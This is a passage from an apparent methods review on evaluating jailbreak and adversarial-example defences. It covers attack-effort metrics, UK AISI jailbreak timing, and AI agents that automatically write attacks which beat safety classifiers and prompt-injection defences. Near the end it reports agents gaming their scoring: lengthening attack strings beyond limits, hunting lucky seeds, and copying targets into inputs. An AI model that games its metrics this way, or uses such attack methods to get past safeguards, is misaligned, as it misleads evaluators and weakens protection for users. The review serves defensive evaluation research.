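The ratio of attempts needed with the defence to attempts needed without it is steadier. To reach a success probability $P$, an attacker needs $\ln(1-P)/\ln(1-p)$ attempts, where $p$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. An even chance of success takes about 7 attempts before the defence and 69 after, and the ratio is about 10.5 for any $P$. In this example, "the attacker needs ten times as many attempts" describes the defence better than any difference between success rates.

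However, some requests are harder to get through than others, and a success rate for single attempts does not show how they differ. An average of 1% could mean that every request has a 1% chance of getting through on each attempt, or that one request in a hundred always gets through and the rest never do. After 500 attempts per request, the attacker would have succeeded on 99% of requests in the first case and 1% in the second. An evaluation must therefore plot success against the number of attempts to distinguish a defence that delays nearly every attack from one that stops nearly every attack.

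Ehghaghi and her co-authors draw such curves with computation on the horizontal axis, measured in TFLOPs (trillions of arithmetic operations), so that attacks needing very different amounts of computation per attempt share one scale. One of their pairs of models consists of Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, and a version of it with extra reinforcement learning for safety. They attacked both with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, allowing ten steps per request and repeating everything with ten random seeds. Besides GCG and PAIR, they used a template attack, which randomly picks one of eight ready-made ways to disguise a request, such as a role-play or an encoding.

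| Attack | Success within ten steps, before → after safety training | TFLOPs needed for 50% success, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 86% → 83% | 21.2 → 24.5 |
| PAIR | 98% → 75% | 31.3 → 44.8 |
| GCG | 36% → 67% | Not reached → 189.0 |

The PAIR curves cross. The attack does better on the safety-trained model with little computation, but better on the original with more. A tester with a small budget would therefore conclude that the training did harm, while one with a larger budget would conclude that it helped. The safety-trained model was more vulnerable to GCG at every budget. Ehghaghi's team suggest this is because the training used natural-language prompts, while GCG produces strange strings of tokens.

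Averages over requests can also hide kinds of harm for which an attack needs little computation. On the safety-trained model, the computation needed for the template attack varied about fivefold between kinds of harm. For cybercrime, the attacker gained more from each unit of computation than before the safety training.

Computation is also a flawed measure. Reaching 50% success with GCG took 20 times as much computation on the largest Qwen2.5 model in the study as on the smallest, but the largest has about 15 times as many parameters, so most of the increase comes from running a bigger network. The totals also include the automated grader that checks each answer. By the paper's formula and typical text lengths, the grader needs several times as much computation to read an answer as the target needs to write it. An attacker who can recognise a useful answer would not need the grader.

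### Timing people

When people are the best attackers, a tester can measure how long they take to find a successful attack. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, by Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), contains an unusually careful comparison of these times. The system continues a short story by one sentence, and a classifier is meant to reject any continuation in which a character gets hurt. An attack succeeds if the classifier accepts a continuation that describes an injury.

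The team trained the classifier on failures that paid contractors had written, automatic paraphrases of those failures, and failures that contractors had found with a special tool. The tool highlights the words that most affect the classifier's score and suggests replacements that lower that score. The team measured the average time per successful attack with and without the tool (95% confidence intervals in brackets).

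| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the attack time in both rows. The tool matters almost as much as the defence, so a tester who let it vary would badly misjudge the defence's effect. Attacking the original classifier by hand and the trained one with the tool would give 20 and 26 minutes, an increase of only 30%. Using the tool only on the original classifier would give 13 and 44 minutes, more than a threefold increase. Varying anything else that helps an attacker, such as seeing the classifier's score after each edit, would also distort the comparison.

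The main test with the tool also accounted for differences between contractors. Each day, the team randomly assigned each contractor to one of four versions of the classifier without telling them which. The team kept the total time spent on each version about equal. Fixing the number of successes instead could have biased the result, because some contractors may have been better at attacking one version than another. Other contractors checked that each submitted sentence described an injury.

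A slower search could mean that failures had become rarer or only harder to find. Ziegler's team have some evidence that they were rarer. The trained classifier caught most attacks written for earlier versions, but attacks written for the trained classifier worked nearly as well on those earlier versions. Training had apparently removed old failures without adding many new ones, which would be an improvement even by Athalye's standard. The remaining failures also looked milder. In the worst of ten examples against the original classifier, a character had lost a hand, while the worst of ten against the trained one only implied that somebody's father had already died.

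For a system that must never fail, 26 minutes is still very little time. The figure also depends on the attacker. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had, partly because they used different tricks.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from late 2025, describes a much larger increase. UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is a government body whose experts test the safeguards of leading models. It measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two systems released six months apart. The earlier system took 10 minutes and the later one more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. Once found, the two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

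There was no gain, then, by the strict standard, but a 40-fold gain by the standard of effort. UK AISI favours the standard of effort. It has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and expects good safeguards to delay misuse at best. But a delay gives governments and companies time to prepare, and UK AISI calls this time an "adaptation buffer". This argument holds even if every defence is eventually broken, provided that the systems attackers would want are the best defended and that the delay is long enough to use.

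The 40-fold figure compares single tests of two systems that differed in more than their safeguards, so it does not isolate the effect of one defence. UK AISI credits the wider progress to a combination of new safety training, live monitoring such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and more effort to find and repair universal jailbreaks. The ten minutes also leave out most of the work, because the expert used a weakness that somebody else had already found and published, while the seven hours were spent developing a new attack. Part of the difference therefore comes from having to invent an attack instead of looking one up. If the new jailbreak became public and stayed unrepaired, breaking the later system might also take only minutes. Progress was also uneven, and requests outside biology were often much easier to get through, even on the same model.

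The time testers need to break a defence also depends on their access, so hours from two tests are comparable only if the testers had the same access both times. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI says it gave UK AISI non-public prototypes, model variants without some of the guardrails, internal policy documents, and the reasoning of the monitoring models. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could attack the others separately. An outsider would probably have needed far longer.

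Attackers also improve with practice, so a defence looks weaker than it is when the team testing it has already broken the undefended system. Six months of extra experience may have shortened UK AISI's seven hours. Random assignment, as in Ziegler's study, spreads the learning evenly across the two systems. Using separate teams for "before" and "after" also works, but the teams have to be large because skill varies widely between people, as it did in Nasr's competition.

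Hours of expert effort may not stay comparable over time. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert using such a technique can do more in an hour than an expert could in 2025, so comparing the hours needed to break a new system with those needed to break an old one would understate the improvement unless somebody attacked the old system again with the new technique.

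### Matching computation

Automatic attacks make it easier to give both models the same search budget. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, did this for text classifiers of up to about 12 billion parameters. On a spam-filtering task, GCG succeeded half the time using a millionth of the computation originally used to train the model. The team then trained the models on attack inputs, using 0.001% of the original training computation, and GCG with the same budget succeeded less than 10% of the time.

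They also turned the question round, fixing attack success at 2% and recording how much computation the attacker needed as the defender trained for longer. On logarithmic axes the results lie near a straight line, so that

$$C_{\text{attack}}\;\propto\;C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s}$$

where $s$ is the slope. It was below 1 for every model size. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, the defender would have to quadruple the training to double the attacker's cost. By this measure attackers had the advantage throughout, although the lines for larger models lay higher, and Howe's team think defence could eventually come out ahead if that trend continues. The slope alone does not settle who runs out of money. The defender trains a model once, whereas GCG in this study started again for each input.

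The increase in the resources an attacker needed applied to a narrow kind of attack. During training, the attack text was always at the end of the message. When the team put it at the beginning, no model size reliably kept its protection. A curve showing the resources needed for one attack cannot rule out a much easier attack, which an attacker will choose instead.

Developers now use far more computing power than academic teams on such searches. For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, OpenAI used over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. That is about 29,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for a day. Nasr's yardstick of 24 hours on a cluster is hard to apply here because it doesn't specify the cluster's size. The GPU hours are also only part of the result, since what the search found and how quickly OpenAI fixed it matter more to users.

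The same system card reports resistance to jailbreaks at several attacker budgets. OpenAI warns that the scores vary more at high budgets, where the model and the grader both have to handle every attack correctly, and it describes the results as directional. The flagship GPT-5.6 model did about as well as its predecessor on this test.

OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company replayed jailbreaks from earlier tests to check that known weaknesses are still fixed, and ran new rounds of automated attacks to find others. To measure the improvement, a tester would have to run the newest attackers on both models with the same budget.

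### Attacks that end without success

An attack that stops before it succeeds is easy to misread. If an attacker gives up after ten hours, we know only that success would have taken longer. Statisticians call such an observation censored.

Say that ten attackers each have ten hours. Four succeed, after 1, 2, 4 and 5 hours, and six do not. Averaging only the successes gives 3 hours, which ignores everyone who struggled. Counting each unfinished run as ten hours gives an average of 7.2, which is also too low. A better estimate divides all the time spent by the number of successes:

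$$\frac{1+2+4+5+6\times 10}{4}=18\text{ hours}$$

Ziegler's team calculated their minutes per attack this way. The calculation assumes the chance of success is the same every hour, which is false if attackers improve with practice or run out of ideas. A survival curve, which estimates the share of attacks still unsuccessful after each hour, does not require that assumption but cannot provide estimates beyond the tenth hour.

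The opposite mistake is to treat an unfinished run as one that would never succeed. Ehghaghi's team record the effort needed to reach 50% success as infinite if an attack has not reached it within ten steps. GCG had reached 36% on the original Qwen3-4B by the tenth step. Their version tries 128 candidates per step, or 1,280 in all, while a standard run tries 256,000. The "infinite" result therefore comes from 0.5% of the usual search, and it shows only that reaching 50% takes more than ten of these steps.

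When no attempt succeeds at all, there is a simple bound. The chance of $n$ independent failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

$$p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

so after 100 failures, success rates of up to about 3% remain plausible. At 3%, another 100 attempts would succeed at least once with 95% probability. A clean test with $n$ attempts is thus weak reassurance against an attacker who can make $n$ more.

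Under the rule, the 1,700 hours spent attacking Constitutional Classifiers++ are consistent with up to about one universal jailbreak every 570 hours. At that rate, ten people working eight-hour days would expect to find one in just over a week. This is a deliberately pessimistic reading of a good result, and it wrongly treats all hours as interchangeable. The bound also covers only the kinds of attack that people tried, and the failure of those attacks is little evidence about whether a new technique would work.

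### Randomised defences and repeated tries

Chuan Guo's team considered it "particularly crucial" that attackers do not know a defence's random choices. Athalye's group later broke the team's image transformations. Randomness makes a defence harder to test, but it may be much less of an obstacle to an attacker who can try again.

Suppose an altered image fools a randomised classifier 30% of the time. Its contribution to the defence's score depends on the rule the tester uses:

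- If an attack must succeed in ten runs out of ten, this image almost certainly counts as safe.
- If the tester averages over runs, it counts as 70% safe.
- If one success in ten is enough, it has a 3% chance of counting as safe.

Athalye's attacks did well even under the first of these rules, which favours the defender most. For the model defended by random activation pruning, using this rule raised the measured accuracy under attack from 0% to less than 10%. If the attack had been somewhat weaker, the choice of rule could have decided whether the defence appeared to work.

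The last rule describes an attacker who can resubmit the image, and who needs about three tries on average. The tester needs about 320 runs of that one image to estimate the 30% to within five points. Finding the image also takes longer, because each step of the search has to average the gradient over several random draws. The attacker has to do this too, but can stop as soon as an image works occasionally, while the tester has to find out how often it works and whether a better one exists. If the tester averages over too few draws, the defence looks stronger than it is, as happened with parametric noise injection.

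How much the randomness protects depends on what happens after a failed try. A spammer can try again with each new message. If a face-recognition lock shuts after three failures, the same image, which succeeds on 30% of tries, has a 66% chance of getting through. If the lock shuts after one failure, the chance is 30%. The defender could also fix the random draw for each input, so that sending the same image again always gives the same answer, but the attacker could then get a new draw by slightly changing one pixel.

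## 2021 to 2026: Programs and AI agents that write new attacks

Comparing two models with the same search budget is unfair if the attack suits only one of them. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues thought that designing an attack suited to the defended model would always need an expert, but within a year other researchers had automated part of that work.

### Searching through known attack parts

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, observed that experts build most adaptive attacks from the same kinds of parts: a search algorithm and its settings, a loss function, and changes that make the network easier to attack, such as removing a layer or approximating its gradient (BPDA). They wrote a program, A³, that tries combinations of these parts on any image classifier.

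A³ first uses a standard attack to find which layers to remove or approximate. An input found on the altered network counts only if it also fools the original. A³ then tries 64 attacks on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images, and repeats until one attack is left. It picks two more attacks the same way, using only the images on which the earlier attacks failed.

On 10 of 24 defences, A³ left accuracy 3 to 51 points lower than AutoAttack did, although the team had added BPDA to AutoAttack to make the contest fair. On the rest it did about as well, typically in half the time. Some of the 24 are the same network with and without an extra defence, which allows a before-and-after comparison on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

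| Network | AutoAttack | A³ |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network | 5.15% | 5.16% |
| with JPEG compression and reverse sigmoid | 15.27% | 5.24% |
| with random rotation | 22.29% | 13.45% |
| Adversarially trained network | 60.04% | 60.01% |
| with JPEG compression and reverse sigmoid | 60.72% | 60.04% |
| with random rotation | 49.53% | 41.99% |

Under AutoAttack, JPEG compression and reverse sigmoid (a layer that obscures gradients) seem to add 10 points to the weak network. Under A³ they add 0.1, mainly because A³ removed the reverse sigmoid during its search. Random rotation still adds 8 points to the weak network under A³, half of the gain under AutoAttack, and it makes the adversarially trained network worse under both attacks.

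Measured accuracy also depended on the time limit. An adversarially trained k-Winners-Take-All network kept 63.56% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255 when each attack had at most 3 seconds per image, but only 17.70% when the limit was 30 seconds. Comparing it with an undefended network at 3 seconds would therefore have been badly misleading, even with the same limit for both.

Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, automated the choice of attacks for a standard suite. Their program, AutoAE, starts with an empty set $\mathbb{A}$ and repeatedly adds the attack $a$ and number of steps $t$ with the largest value of

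$$\frac{Q(\mathbb{A}\oplus\langle a,t\rangle)-Q(\mathbb{A})}{t}$$

where $Q$ is the share of images that at least one attack in the set breaks. If one candidate breaks 30 more images in 10 steps and another breaks 50 more in 25, the program adds the first, which gains three images per step instead of two. An attack's extra contribution can only shrink as the set grows, and the team use this to prove that the finished set breaks at least 63% as many images as the best possible set with the same number of steps. The proof covers only the network on which the program builds the set, and only the attacks it can choose from.

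Liu and his co-authors used adversarially trained networks to build two such sets of attacks, then ran them on 45 RobustBench defences. The sets beat the best known attack on 29 of those defences. They are a better fixed suite but not an adaptive attack, because they were not changed to suit each defence.

### GPT-4 writes the code

A³ can only combine parts that people have already programmed, whereas a language model can write new code. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write code for attacking AI-Guardian, a defence from the 2023 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. AI-Guardian covers part of each image with a secret pattern before classifying it, then translates the answer through a secret reshuffling of the labels. It was designed for attackers who can see the underlying network and query the protected system but don't know the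 pattern or the reshuffling.

Carlini worked out how to recover AI-Guardian's secrets from its answers, and GPT-4 wrote all the attack code. On the inventors' MNIST models, with a budget of 0.25, the attack produced its chosen wrong label for 92% of images. Carlini therefore reports a remaining robustness of 8%, against a claimed 98%. When any wrong label counted as a success, accuracy fell to 0%, so AI-Guardian was no better than no defence. The original evaluation had shown that its attacks were failing, because they succeeded less than 30% of the time even when they could change pixels by twice the full range of values.

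Carlini came up with all the ideas in this attack. GPT-4 implemented his bad ideas as readily as his good ones, did not ask for clarification when an instruction was unclear, and repeated mistakes he had already corrected. Carlini was sure he could have written the code faster by hand.

### Agents that attack a defence alone

Two years later, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do the whole job. The team used automatic filters to find 1,652 papers, out of 612,495, that might describe a defence against adversarial examples. From these they chose 211 by hand that had public code and differed enough from one another. Most of the code would not run even after hours of work, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. The team added 24 implementations from a Google self-study course, whose creators had rewritten known defences to be as easy to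 analyse as possible.

An agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within a fixed perturbation budget. It breaks the defence if the classifier's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the clean ones. The team had the agent work in four stages: get the classifier running in a standard form, obtain usable gradients, try a single gradient step (FGSM), and extend that to many steps (PGD). The table includes later results from the final version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025).

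| Attacker | Teaching exercises broken | Research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The oldest of the three models in Anthropic's Claude family did almost as well as the newest on the exercises but broke less than half as much research code, so success on tidy examples is a poor predictor of success on real ones.

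Many attacks failed for reasons unrelated to robustness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 research implementations running in the required form, obtained gradients for 22, and completed a successful attack on 11. No agent in the first round broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version.

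The scoring rule also makes 100% an unrealistic target. Mądry's adversarially trained network keeps just over half of its clean accuracy under the best known attack, so even that attack would not count as a break. Some attacks in the benchmark probably fail because the defence works.

Other failures are clearly due to the agents. They broke the first and third versions of Sabre but left the second at 99.2% accuracy, although Carlini had broken that version by adding one line of code. On *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, they got accuracy no lower than 83.7%, while the corrected attack by Zhang's team had reduced it to 11%.

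These scores are out of date. The project's public table of runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, ends with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and no results from 2026 models on this benchmark seem to be public.

### Agents that improve the attack algorithm

In *Claudini* (2026), newer agents wrote algorithms that, like GCG, search for a short string of tokens that forces a language model to produce a chosen output. The agents started with a library of 33 published methods and their results. In each round, an agent read the earlier results, programmed a new variant, ran it with a fixed amount of computation, and used the score to decide what to try next. The team then tested the finished algorithms on targets the agents had never seen and, in one experiment, on new models.

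In the first experiment, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request. On 40 other requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best published method got past the safeguard 47.5% of the time. The best algorithms from two separate agent runs succeeded 75% and 80% of the time. The team picked these two by their success on the same 40 requests, which inflates their success rates slightly, but the published method was likewise the best of 33.

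The second experiment is a harder test of whether the algorithms generalise. The agents developed them by trying to force three ordinary models to output random tokens. The team then used the algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which belongs to a different model family and was trained to resist such attacks.

| Attack, with equal computation per attempt | Success on Meta-SecAlign-70B |
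|---|---|
| Best published method, after automatic tuning | 82% |
| Best algorithm from GPT-5.5 | 92% |
| Best algorithms from Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 | 100% |

The agents' measured advantage depends on how well the existing methods are tuned. A blog post on the March version, *AI Agent Research*, gives the best existing method's success rate as 56%, which puts the agents 44 points ahead. The updated version gives 82%, which reduces their lead to 18 points. New attacks, like new defences, need to be tested against well-tuned methods because poor tuning can exaggerate their advantage.

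The new algorithms were also not better on every model. Averaged over five models, the best new algorithm had a loss of 1.85 on unseen random targets, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned published method (lower is better). But on Llama-2-7B, one of the models used for practice, a tuned version of plain GCG scored 3.05, and none of the agent's listed algorithms did better than 3.97. Testers should therefore use new attacks as well as the old ones.

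### How much came from earlier work

*Claudini* tested how much the agents depended on the library by giving two of them only GCG and internet access. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a best training loss of 0.12 with the full library and 2.12 with only GCG supplied. GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 and 6.03, respectively. Even in the restricted setting, the Claude agent found another published method online and used it.

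The winning algorithms were mostly recombinations of existing methods. One safeguard run ended with a hybrid of two published methods, and the other added a standard way of escaping dead ends to a third published method. Most of the intermediate variants changed only numerical settings. The team saw no fundamentally new algorithm, but they suspect their set-up discouraged one because the agents had to run a complete attack to test each idea.

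This is less of a weakness than it sounds, because Tramèr's team also used well-known techniques to break their thirteen defences. The difficult part was seeing which technique to use against each defence, and *Claudini* is weaker evidence of that ability than its success rates suggest. The algorithms that beat Meta-SecAlign came from work on unrelated models, so they are stronger attacks but not adaptive ones. The safeguard run did adapt to its target, but only by improving a search that already worked about half the time.

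*AutoAdvExBench* tests the 2020 claim more directly. Its agents had to read a defence's code and write an attack for it, and they broke more than a third of the research implementations. Adaptive attacks can be automated for some defences, so the claim is wrong as a general rule. The narrower finding behind it, that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, still stands. Nobody has shown that an agent can replace an expert on the hardest cases.

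### The same agent on both models

With an attacker that a tester can copy, a before-and-after comparison could run as follows:

1. Give one copy of an agent the undefended model and another copy the defended one, with the same tools, library and budget. Neither sees the other's work.
2. Repeat this several times, because runs differ.
3. Try every resulting attack on both models, and count an input as broken if any of them succeeds.
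4. Score the results on new inputs, with a grader that the agents cannot change.

This removes one advantage that human testers have on their second attempt, since a fresh copy has learned nothing from attacking the first model. Software security research already makes similar comparisons. *ExploitGym* (2026) tests whether agents can turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Given two hours per vulnerability and with standard defences switched off, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and GPT-5.5 on 120. Switching the defences on reduced success substantially, but some attacks still worked.

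Equal budgets still do not guarantee equally good attacks. If an agent cannot get the defended model's code to run, it may return the images unchanged, and the model then keeps its full clean accuracy. Across *AutoAdvExBench*, the defended models average 85.8% accuracy on unchanged images. A tester therefore has to check how far the agent got, and repair the code or extend the budget before treating a failed attack as evidence that the defence works.

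Published attacks cause a different bias. An agent's training data may include an attack on an older defence, but the agent must work out how to attack a new one, which makes the new defence look better. In early 2025, giving agents the relevant attack paper did not significantly help them, but more capable agents may make better use of such papers.

Agents also exploit the scoring. After about 95 versions in one *Claudini* run, the Claude agent began lengthening the attack string beyond the limit, searching for random seeds that happened to score well and starting from earlier solutions. Its training score improved greatly, but its results on unseen requests did not. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found that it could copy the random target into the input at the start, because the input was longer than the target. This works for any random target, so GPT-5.5 got the best score of any agent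 on unseen ones. The method's weakness as an attack showed only on Meta-SecAlign, where it did worse than the tuned published methods. Testing on new examples of the same task may therefore not be enough to catch an agent that has found a loophole in it.

*AutoRISE* (2026) limits some of this by letting its agent edit only one file, the attack program. A separate program runs each version for a fixed time and scores it with three automated judges. The agent can still learn what the judges wrongly accept, so people have to check a sample of the successes.

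### Attackers that find too little

Ready-made automated attackers vary widely in strength. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new prompt injections for each defence. On an agent running GPT-4o mini, five defences had stopped nearly all fixed attacks, but AutoDojo succeeded against four of them, all except Progent. *APEX* (2026), which proposes another defence, tried AutoDojo on a system running DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found that it hardly improved on the original fixed attacks. The paper sensibly left AutoDojo out of its adaptive tests because it put too little pressure on the defence.

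A comparison also can't detect much improvement if the attack rarely succeeds against the undefended model. In *AutoPI* (2026), none of four adaptive attackers succeeded in more than 6.2% of the scenarios on Claude Haiku 5.5. Even a perfect extra defence could therefore lower any one attacker's success rate by at most 6.2 percentage points. The low rates may mean that the model is robust or that the attackers missed most of the attacks that would work.

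*Adaptive Adversaries* shows the value of letting an attacker adapt and the limits of using only one attacker. On the same 21 scenarios, with the same attackers, defenders and scoring, attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first turn and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time within 15 rounds. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one found alone. Human attackers can find additional attacks, as they did in the competition run by Nasr and colleagues.
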